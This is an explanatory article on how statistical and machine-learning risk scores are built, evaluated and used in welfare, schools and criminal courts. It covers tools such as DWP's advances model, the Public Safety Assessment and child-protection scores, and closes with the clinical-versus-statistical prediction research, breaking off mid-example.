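# Machine-learning classifiers in welfare, education and the courts, and how far they should replace or assist human judgement

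## What a classifier does and the three roles it can take in a decision

A classifier is a statistical model, fitted to past cases, that assigns a new case to a category or estimates the probability that it belongs there. Welfare agencies, schools, universities and courts use classifiers to predict whether an unchecked benefit claim is wrong, a student will drop out, or a defendant released before trial will be arrested again. The number the model gives a case is its risk score. Officials made these judgements long before risk scores existed, and people now disagree about how much of that work, if any, classifiers should take over.

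Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a fairly typical classifier. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and some of these requests are fraudulent. According to *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, a model trained on past fraudulent requests has given each new request a risk score since around 2022, and staff review those that score above a set level.

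### From past records to a score

Developers begin by choosing a recorded outcome for the model to predict. For the advances model, this is what happened to earlier requests, according to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The choice matters because the recorded outcome is often only a stand-in for what the agency cares about. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), a review of machine learning in the public sector, points out that agencies often cannot measure that directly. Arrests, for example, are an imperfect measure of crime, and undetected fraud is recorded as an honest claim.

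Alongside the outcome, the files hold facts that officials knew at the time: age, earnings, earlier claims. Fitting a model means finding the rule that, applied to those facts, comes closest to the outcomes on record. The oldest method still in wide use is logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a claim is wrong, each x is a fact about the claim, and the fitting procedure sets the weights b. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose a claim with no unusual features has odds of 1 to 20 of being wrong, an earlier overpayment triples those odds, and earnings that vary from month to month double them. The probability of being wrong is then just under 5% for a claim with neither feature and 23% for a claim with both, whose odds are 6 to 20.

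An agency can turn this into a points scale by rounding, giving 3 points for the earlier overpayment and 2 for the varying earnings. The Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor scale for pretrial decisions in American courts, appears to have got its weights this way, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The rounding loses some information, since odds multiply and points add, but it lets a clerk work out the score on paper.

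Other methods build on decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest grows many trees on random portions of the data and averages their answers. Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods can pick up combinations, such as varying earnings that matter only for the self-employed, which a plain regression misses unless someone adds them by hand. Whether this improves predictions depends on the data. For predicting crime, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed, and they could identify only one body, Pennsylvania's parole board, that uses a model this complex. They suggest the reason is that criminal justice files typically hold only a few facts (age, record, pending charges), which leaves little for a complex model to find.

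A flexible model can reproduce the records it was fitted to almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold back some past cases when fitting the model, then measure how well it does on them. This test can still overstate the model's accuracy if the held-back cases come from the same years and place as the rest, because they share whatever was peculiar to that time and place. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that performance can drop a good deal once conditions change, for example when the labour market shifts or fraudsters learn what attracts attention. Testing on later cases is harder for the model and more realistic. DWP monitors its model in use and retrains it if performance falls significantly.

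The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the agency treats a case differently, and data alone cannot determine where to put it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical office, 100 of 1,000 benefit claims are wrong. The office's classifier flags 150 claims, of which 60 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
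| Claim is correct | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flagged case in which the outcome does not occur, and a false negative is an unflagged case in which it does. The table gives three rates, each with a different denominator. Of the 150 flags, 60 are right, or 40%. Of the 100 wrong claims, the tool catches 60, or 60%. Of the 900 correct claims, it flags 90, a false positive rate of 10%. A minister can therefore correctly say that the tool catches most wrong claims, and a claimants' group can correctly complain that most of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

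Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool gets 870 of 1,000 claims right, or 87%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%.

The office can move the threshold without touching the model:

| Claims flagged | Wrong claims caught | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of errors caught | False positive rate |
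|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 30% | 2% |
| 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 80% | 24% |

Raising the number of flags from 150 to 300 catches 20 more wrong claims but puts 130 more people with correct claims under examination. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an undetected error costs the public and how much an examination burdens the person, and people can weigh these differently while agreeing on every number in the table. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the threshold as a normative choice, not an empirical one. In practice, staffing often determines the threshold. An office with time for 150 reviews takes the 150 highest scores, so whoever set the budget has decided how many errors to let through. At the lowest threshold, an agency examines everybody, which is roughly what DWP did before it had the model, when it required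 every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance.

The rates change with the threshold, so researchers also use a measure that doesn't depend on it, usually the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, 100 wrong claims and 900 correct ones make 90,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct claim. The three thresholds divide the claims into four bands. If a pair in the same band counts as half, the wrong claim scores higher in about 82% of pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.82. The invented tool is therefore rather better than many real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six instruments for pretrial decisions in which the values ran from 0.64 to 0.73.

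AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed. Of the 50 highest-scoring claims in the example, 30 are wrong, so a calibrated model would have given them an average probability of 60%. If the model had given them an average of 90% without changing the order, the AUC and every row of the table would be the same, but a supervisor who read the scores as probabilities would expect 45 wrong claims rather than 30. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few validation studies in criminal justice report calibration.

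The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 10% in this office. If the tool is moved to a second office where only 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong, and it still catches 60% of errors with a 10% false positive rate, it flags 12 wrong claims and 98 correct ones, so only 11% of its flags are right. Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare. This is a large part of why the same technique can look sensible for benefit errors and reckless for very rare harms to children. All of these figures are averages over everybody and can hide different rates for different groups.

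In its July fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP uses two of these measures for a real model. They are the share of scored requests that the model predicts to be high risk (15% in the invented office) and the share of those that an official then confirms as fraudulent (40% in the invented office). DWP also says the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. The equivalent for the invented tool is four times, since 40% is four times the base rate of 10%.

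### Deciding, advising and selecting

The same score can do quite different work depending on where an agency puts it in the procedure.

In some procedures, the decision depends only on whether the classifier's score meets a threshold. For example, a lender's website may refuse a credit application because its score is too low, with no employee ever reading it. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, notes that European data protection law uses this case as an example of automated decision-making. In such procedures, every false positive or false negative affects the applicant or the lender unless somebody corrects it afterwards.

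In other decisions, a person uses the score as advice. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receives a score together with the police report and the lawyers' arguments. The judge may follow the tool's recommendation or depart from it, which researchers call an override. The quality of the decisions depends on the judge as much as on the model.

The advances model instead selects requests for review. Those it marks as high risk go to a DWP employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model selected the case, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group. The score therefore cannot sway the employee's reading of the file as a risk score might sway a judge's.

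When a classifier selects which cases officials examine, it affects outcomes even though a person decides every examined case. DWP's description of the tool as involving "no automated decision making" leaves out this effect. Suppose, in the worked example, that the officials who review the 150 flagged claims never make a mistake. They clear the 90 correct claims and stop the 60 wrong ones, but the other 40 wrong claims are still paid because nobody examines them. The officials also cannot spare the 90 people with correct claims from being examined. For advances the examination is light, and DWP puts the median delay for flagged requests that staff later approve at one day. An agency that suspended payments during a check would place a much heavier burden on them, even with an identical table of errors.

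The choice of which cases to check also affects what an agency learns. If two towns have the same share of wrong claims but the tool flags more claims in one of them, even officials who judge every claim correctly will find more errors there, and that town will look worse in the agency's files. A model trained on those files will reproduce the distortion. This is a form of what researchers call selective labels, where the agency sees outcomes only for the cases it handled in a certain way. A random control group like DWP's partly corrects the problem, because the department also learns something about requests that the model would have let pass.

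In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) make the legal version of this argument. Automated steps early in a procedure can rule out later results regardless of what people contribute at the end, and a law that applies only to the final step will miss this. They also observe that a procedure with adequate human input overall can still leave some people with none. This happens with the advances model, where a request is approved automatically if no fraud control flags it, though honest claimants will welcome that.

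A harder case is the "visa streaming" tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised applicants in some levels more closely than others. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (quoted in Palmiotto). Officers may well have signed each refusal, but that did not answer the complaint, which was about who came under suspicion in the first place. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

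### Automation without prediction

A procedure can be fully automatic and contain no classifier. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes software that applies rules people wrote by hand from software that applies rules derived from patterns in data. Australia's Robodebt scheme used hand-written rules and predicted nothing. It spread a person's yearly tax-office earnings evenly over the fortnights of the year and could raise a debt wherever the average differed from what the person had reported. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, explains that the law required officials to look at what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. A lawyer could therefore find the fault by reading the rule. Reading a classifier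 rarely reveals comparable faults, so to find its errors someone has to collect counts like those in the tables above.

A tool in any of the three roles may have learned its classifications from data or may apply rules that somebody wrote. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory in aged care since November 2025, sets an older person's funding level from information that a human assessor collects, and the assessor cannot override the result, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The tool's output is therefore the decision, even though a professional has assessed the person. Public accounts of the dispute do not make clear whether the tool learned its classifications or follows written rules.

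### Three questions about any tool

For classifiers proper, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three empirical questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than officials do without it, and whether officials decide better when they have it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The invented tool does predict the outcome, but the office would lose by letting it choose if experienced officials, reading the same 1,000 files, would have picked out 150 claims of which 75 were wrong. Officials may have unrecorded information, meaning things they can learn about a case that are not in the tool's data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples are a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. Officials may also respond to fatigue or to a person's manner, which carry little or no information. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each tool.

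The third question is separate from the first two. A tool that outperforms the average judge has no effect if judges ignore it. Judges might still benefit from a tool that performs worse than they do on its own, if it flags the cases they tend to get wrong. Better decisions also may not leave anyone better off if the help that follows a correct flag does not work.

DWP's "around 3 times" figure compares its model with drawing requests at random, so it shows that the model predicts better than chance, but not that it picks better than experienced staff would. The number of people the model affects directly is modest. Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department's permanent secretary told MPs staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

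## The tools in use in welfare, education and the courts

### Benefit checks in Britain and France

In 2025 the advances model was the only machine-learning model that DWP ran at scale, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. It had saved little money. In the letter that Civil Service World reported, the permanent secretary put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, or at most about £700 for each flagged request that staff rejected. DWP cannot say what share of the loss this represents, because it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. Its estimate of the loss for 2024–25 runs from nothing to £60 million.

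By then the department was building more models. In early 2025 Sir Peter Schofield, then its permanent secretary, told MPs about work on undeclared partners, self-employment and capital, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether an existing Universal Credit award is correct. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Schofield's successor, Dame Sarah Healey, said the model was meant to help officials prioritise cases and that the department would consider alternatives if it did not perform as expected. A spokesperson promised that staff would always make the decision on a selected claim. The model therefore selects claims, as the advances model does, but it applies to people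 already receiving the benefit rather than people asking for an advance. DWP is keeping some of the criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, has found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. The group uses the figure to argue that reviews put many people with correct claims under needless stress. If the 21% reflects how DWP chose cases before the trial, the model is useful only if reviews of the cases it selects find errors noticeably more often.

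The trial is a change from DWP's stated practice. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). But in a forum thread that year, *‘There will always be a human intervention’ ... in targeted case reviews*, a welfare adviser quoted a legal blog's account of a "risk-based system" that assessed every Universal Credit claim older than six months and suggested a sample for review. Both accounts could be accurate if the system applied human-written rules without calculating a score. Outsiders could not check because DWP had blacked out the relevant part of one of its data protection assessments.

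An MP asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion it had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. On 22 October 2026, shortly before the trial became public, the minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). She gave no figures. Her answer is compatible with the trial because a case review checks accuracy, though a reviewer who suspects fraud can presumably pass the claim on.

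DWP also uses prediction to decide whom to help. One of its models identifies child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (October 2026) gives the department's own estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. The bank checks that DWP launched the same month do not use prediction. Banks compare accounts with fixed eligibility rules, such as limits on savings, and report possible breaches. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag alone cannot determine anyone's entitlement.

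France has scored benefit recipients for much longer. Since about 2011 its family benefit funds have used a logistic regression to score each household every month, from 0 to 1, on the risk that the fund is overpaying it. They inspect households with high scores first, and an inspection can include a home visit. In 2026 Claire Hédon, who as Défenseure des droits heads the public body that protects people's rights against the administration, warned about the spread of such scoring across the family, health and pension funds. According to the French magazine Entrevue, she is concerned that a false positive can mean a suspended benefit and weeks of paperwork to prove one's good faith, and that people cannot contest a selection they don't know about. The check itself is a burden even if, as the authorities usually reply, the tools only assist and a person stays in control.

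### Food stamps in the United States

American states are buying new tools quickly because a 2025 federal law gives them a strong financial reason to. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), but the federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs. The Associated Press article *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) defines the rate as the percentage of benefits that states pay above or below the correct amount, primarily because of mistakes. The national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, so most states could have to pay.

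The rate is a poor guide to fraud, as 21 state attorneys general complained in a letter to Democrats in Congress (KJZZ, *Mayes, coalition of attorneys general ask incoming lawmakers to stop further SNAP*, 2026). They also pointed out that federal reviewers estimate the rate from a sample, so a state with a true rate of 8% may be given a much higher or lower one. Arizona, with a rate of nearly 11%, stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

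Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have bought AI to analyse cases and flag potential problems. Michigan's health department told state senators in March 2026 that it was using AI so it could review more cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). ArcaMax reports that software in New York City looks for mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case. The analytics company SAS, which sells a product for reducing these errors, says one of its staff spent three months travelling to dozens of states to discuss it.

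Public descriptions often leave it unclear whether such a tool is a classifier. "AI" may mean a model trained on past errors, hand-written consistency checks, or a language model like those behind chatbots. Government Executive (2026) describes a language model that answers caseworkers' questions about policy and cites its sources. It makes no predictions about the client, and the caseworker decides eligibility.

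States have also released little evidence that the flagging tools work, and Marketplace calls the systems "untested". In August 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked the state for proof, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). It wanted to know in particular whether the software makes mistakes when applications are complicated or the applicant's first language is not English. The ACLU worries more that the new penalties give a state a reason to deny benefits wrongly.

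Florida's final SNAP error rate for 2025 was 12.97%, according to Florida Phoenix's *Senate president points to DeSantis administration for high SNAP error rates* (2026). The legislature set aside $4 million and told the responsible department to hire a vendor to analyse eligibility decisions with machine learning, correct the wrong ones and find out why they occur. The department signed its contract on 11 September, after the periods covered by the preliminary rates, which averaged 14.49% for the fiscal year through March 2026 and 14.61% through May. These rates therefore cannot show whether the tool works, although in November Florida Phoenix's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) cited the increase as a sign that the effort "appears to have had the opposite effect".

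Some of the states reporting the largest improvements relied mainly on methods other than AI. Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* reports that Indiana's error rate fell from 9.77% to a preliminary 6.06% after the state funded 65 posts for a team that reviews cases before benefits go out and added alerts for common mistakes. Arizona's rate fell from 10.80% to 6.48% with the help of a call centre and continuous checks against employers' wage records. These are the states' own preliminary figures, and Cato supports the penalties. Arizona has also cut more people from the program than any other state, according to KJZZ, so its lower rate may partly reflect a different caseload. Anyone crediting AI with a falling error rate would need to separate its effect from the effects of these other measures.

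### Child protection

Child welfare agencies use risk scores at several points, from the first hotline call to decisions about foster care. In 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, offered state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each to pilot predictive analytics (funding notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037, quoted in *The Number That Knocks*, PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026). The uses it sought include help with decisions at hotline intake, flags for high-risk cases during investigations, risk scores that forecast maltreatment, and analytics for recruiting and keeping foster families.

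Applications closed on 13 July 2026. The agency expected to make awards around 30 September and to hold further rounds in June 2027 and June 2028. In July the agency had only invited applications, although PMC Intelligence Desk, which campaigns against these tools, said in its subtitle that Washington was already paying for more of them. The notice refers to forecasting maltreatment, but the best-known tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the county will place a child in foster care within two years.

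Los Angeles County uses its Risk Stratification Model after the hotline stage to identify high-risk cases among families already under investigation, so that supervisors can give those cases more attention. According to Project Milk Carton (2026), the group behind the PMC newsletter, the county tried the model in three offices, claimed that child safety improved, and announced in late 2024 that it would adopt the model permanently and expand its use.

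Los Angeles County had earlier tested a tool called AURA. In the test, which ended in 2014, AURA identified 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives, so only about 4% of its flags were right. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem in the worked example, and the county dropped the project. A tool used in Illinois had calibration problems. It gave more than 4,100 children a probability of death or serious injury of at least 90%. If those probabilities had been calibrated, about 3,700 or more of the children would have died or been seriously injured. Children whose deaths made the news had not received high scores, and the agency's director shut the program down in December 2017. In June 2022, Oregon stopped using a hotline tool modelled on Allegheny's and went back to an older points scale that fits on a form.

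### Schools and universities

The stated purpose of most prediction in education is to offer students help. A dropout early-warning system, such as Wisconsin's, estimates each pupil's probability of not graduating on time, and school staff choose whom to support. University early-alert systems use grades, attendance and activity on the course website to flag students who may fail or leave. An adviser then contacts them.

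In admissions, some models estimate how likely an applicant is to enrol if offered a place, and recruiters use the estimates to direct their attention and sometimes financial aid. Others predict what an admissions committee would decide. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used one to sort doctoral applications for review, then dropped it in 2020. Course placement models estimate a new student's chance of passing a college-level class, and the college uses the estimate to place the student in that class or a remedial one.

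Automated essay-marking systems predict the mark a human examiner would give, and examiners check some of the scripts. AI-writing detectors estimate how likely it is that a chatbot wrote a text, or how much of the text it wrote, and a teacher decides whether to accuse the student.

Nevada uses a score to allocate extra school funding for pupils at risk. It used to count pupils from low-income families as at risk, and there were more than 270,000 of them. In 2023 it switched to a score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds the schools' records. The company's model estimates each pupil's chance of graduating on time from dozens of facts, such as grades, absences and disciplinary incidents. The state counted only pupils in roughly the bottom fifth of scores as at risk, and their number fell below 65,000.

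No teacher or official considers these pupils individually, so the score determines which of them attract the extra money, although the school still decides how to spend it. Much of the fall in numbers came from the choice of threshold. A higher cut-off would have included more pupils, and the state would have had to find more money or give less for each child. The switch also changed what "at risk" meant. A poor child with good grades and regular attendance may well graduate on time, but under the old measure, poverty itself was a reason for extra help.

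### The Public Safety Assessment, step by step

Criminal courts use the most thoroughly documented tools. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs a judge's first decision after an arrest, which is whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions provide the PSA to judges.

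The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history, and does not require an interview. It then adds up points from a published scale separately for each outcome, as shown in the columns below.

| Fact | Missing a court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | see next row |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
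| Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for either kind | 1 | 1 for either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | (as above) |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
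| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

The third step converts the three sums into outputs. The first sum, which can reach 7, and the second, which can reach 13, each become a score from 1 to 6, for missing court and for a new arrest respectively. The third becomes a yes-or-no flag for violence, which appears at 4 points or more.

Suppose a 21-year-old with no convictions, who missed one court date last year, is arrested for shoplifting while another charge is pending. The pending charge and the missed date give 3 points for the risk of missing court, which convert to a score of 4. For the risk of a new arrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3 and the missed date 1. These 6 points also convert to a score of 4. The violence points total 1, so there is no flag. If the same person were 23, the new-arrest points would total 4 and the score would be 3. Anyone with the form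 can check these calculations, and a defence lawyer who finds a wrong entry can show exactly how it affects the scores.

In the fourth step, a local table turns the scores into a recommendation. The scores mean the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table, typically a grid with one score along each side. For the defendant above, the recommendation might be release with a reminder before each hearing in one county, and regular supervision in a stricter one. Officials make the value judgement about thresholds when they draw up the grid, before any particular defendant appears.

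Finally, the judge receives a report with the scores, the nine facts, the events behind them and the recommendation, and is free to ignore it. The other information available to judges varies. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges made this first decision from documents alone, without a hearing or arguments from either side. Apart from the PSA, they had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they chose to look up. Some defendants had no score because Utah's software could not read certain records from other states.

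Imai and colleagues also point out that the PSA estimates what will happen if the court releases a defendant without intervening, but not how much bail or supervision would change that. More accurate predictions would not remove this limit. Two defendants with identical scores may respond quite differently to the same condition, and the judge has to guess which of them it would help.

### Other court tools

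Most other criminal justice tools are used later in the process. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which dates from the 1990s, is one of the most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation. An assessor interviews the offender and scores 54 items on subjects such as criminal record, work, family, friends and drug use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that researchers based the form of the scale on theory and earlier studies instead of using an algorithm to derive it from the data. Its designers offered it as a more systematic alternative to clinical judgement.

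COMPAS, a commercial product from Equivant, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for risks such as reoffending, and is best known for a dispute over its error rates for black and white defendants. Equivant publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest to predict whether a prisoner, if released, will be arrested for a violent crime, for another crime or not at all. Board members see the forecast when they decide on parole.

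Probation officers in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). The officer rates the person's circumstances and problems, and the system adds statistical predictions. One of them, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, uses age, sex and criminal record to estimate the chance of a proven reoffence within two years. The results inform court reports, sentence plans and supervision.

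Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools now deployed in criminal justice appear to use older statistical methods, such as regressions and points scales, rather than newer machine learning. They add that the opacity of complex models may have slowed their spread. The conclusion relies on a 2021 review, and their own searches were targeted rather than exhaustive and focused heavily on the United States, so they could have missed recent purchases elsewhere. Still, it is a useful corrective to talk of "AI in the courts", which can suggest that the typical tool resembles a chatbot.

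### Limits on language models in court

Some judges now use chatbots, and courts are writing rules for their use. Senior judges in England and Wales first published guidance in December 2023. It says that language models may be useful for summarising text or for administrative work, recommends against using them for legal research and analysis, and holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or write judgments. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties. This category excludes purely administrative tools.

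India's Supreme Court has proposed the broadest restrictions of these in its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, dated 3 June 2026 and released for public consultation. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, quotes the draft's central principle, that AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". The draft would let courts use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and checking documents. It would forbid AI from adjudicating or sentencing, and no authority could relax the ban.

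The prohibition also covers all risk scoring and expressly lists predictions of reoffending, bail eligibility and witness credibility. The English guidance covers judges' use of chatbots and does not affect OASys. Read literally, the Indian draft could rule out even a nine-item points scale if the courts treated it as AI. The draft is proposed for a court system with a backlog of more than 56 million cases.

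### The tools compared

| Tool | Outcome predicted | Method | Role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit advances model (UK) | Fraudulent request for an advance | Machine learning | Selects | In use |
| Targeted Case Review model (UK) | Incorrect Universal Credit award | Machine learning, some criteria confidential | Selects | On trial |
| Child maintenance model (UK) | Breakdown of payments | Machine learning | Selects, for help | In use |
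| Family-benefit score (France) | Overpayment | Logistic regression | Selects | In use |
| Food-stamp review (Florida) | Incorrect eligibility decision | Machine learning | Selects | Contract signed September 2026 |
| Food-stamp review (Michigan) | Payment error | "AI", type unclear | Selects | In use |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care placement within two years | Regression | Advises | In use since 2016 |
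| Risk Stratification Model (Los Angeles) | High risk among families under investigation | Statistical model | Selects | Adopted permanently, expanding |
| Infinite Campus score (Nevada) | Failure to graduate on time | Machine learning | Decides who counts for extra funding | Adopted 2023 |
| Dropout warnings and early alerts | Dropping out, or failing a course | Regression or machine learning | Selects or advises | In use |
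| Course placement | Passing a college-level class | Regression or points scale | Decides or advises | In use |
| Essay marking | A human examiner's mark | Machine learning | Decides or advises | In use |
| AI-writing detectors | Text written by a chatbot | Machine learning | Advises | In use |
| Public Safety Assessment (US) | Missed court date, new arrest, new violent arrest | Points scale | Advises | In use in dozens of jurisdictions |
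| LSI-R | Reoffending | Points scale | Advises | In wide use |
| COMPAS (US) | Reoffending, among other risks | Apparently a weighted sum | Advises | In use |
| Parole forecast (Pennsylvania) | Arrest after release, violent or other | Random forest | Advises | Documented in 2017 |
| OASys (England and Wales) | Proven reoffending | Officer's ratings plus regression | Advises | In use |

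## The case for letting the score decide

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the statistical method a formula or table combines them. The case for letting scores decide starts from Meehl's finding that the statistical method rarely does worse.

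The methods differ in how they combine facts, whatever kind they are. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, or a psychiatrist's rating of his character. So under this view professionals would still have plenty to do, but they would no longer make the final judgement.

### The comparisons

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with a formula's. The formula did at least as well in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable.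 Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everybody.

The largest collection of such studies, the meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, the professional was in 6–16%, and the two were about level in the rest. A substantial difference was roughly that between being right in 50% of cases and in 60%. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl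 said professionals did better in no more than 5% of studies, an estimate slightly kinder to formulas, which he favoured, than the published range. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) later found a 13% advantage for statistical methods over mental health practitioners in their most stringent set of studies.

Where the formula and the professionals did equally well, supporters favour the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that deciding by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The professionals also had an advantage in most of the studies, because they had all the information used in the formula and more. Grove and Meehl found that experience and training made little difference, and that the few studies in which the professionals did better were not concentrated in any one field.

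These studies range from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy, so they are indirect evidence about any particular court or benefit office. A closer case comes from Pennsylvania, where researchers followed prisoners whom interviewers had assessed for parole in 1977 and 1978. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that about a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings correlated with the outcomes at 0.06 at most, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22.

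Neither figure is impressive. The comparison also leaves out the 15% of prisoners who were refused parole, and the interviewers may have been right about many of them. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics invent a new excuse for each study and test none of them. That is a fair complaint about the literature as a whole, but it does not show what the refused prisoners would have done.

### Three factors and equal weights

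In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) found that a formula can predict well even if nobody has worked out the best weights. He compared predictions of how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although he could use only 23 students for this comparison. A regression on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's first university reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. Adding up the same three factors with equal weights gave 0.48.

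Factors have to be on a common scale before they can be added. Suppose a school wants to find pupils at risk of dropping out. Its pupils miss 10 days a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 days. Ana missed 20 days, which is two standard deviations above average, so she scores 2 for absence. The average mark is 65 with a standard deviation of 10, and low marks indicate risk, so her mark of 75 gives her a score of −1. The school does the same for failed courses and for two other pupils.

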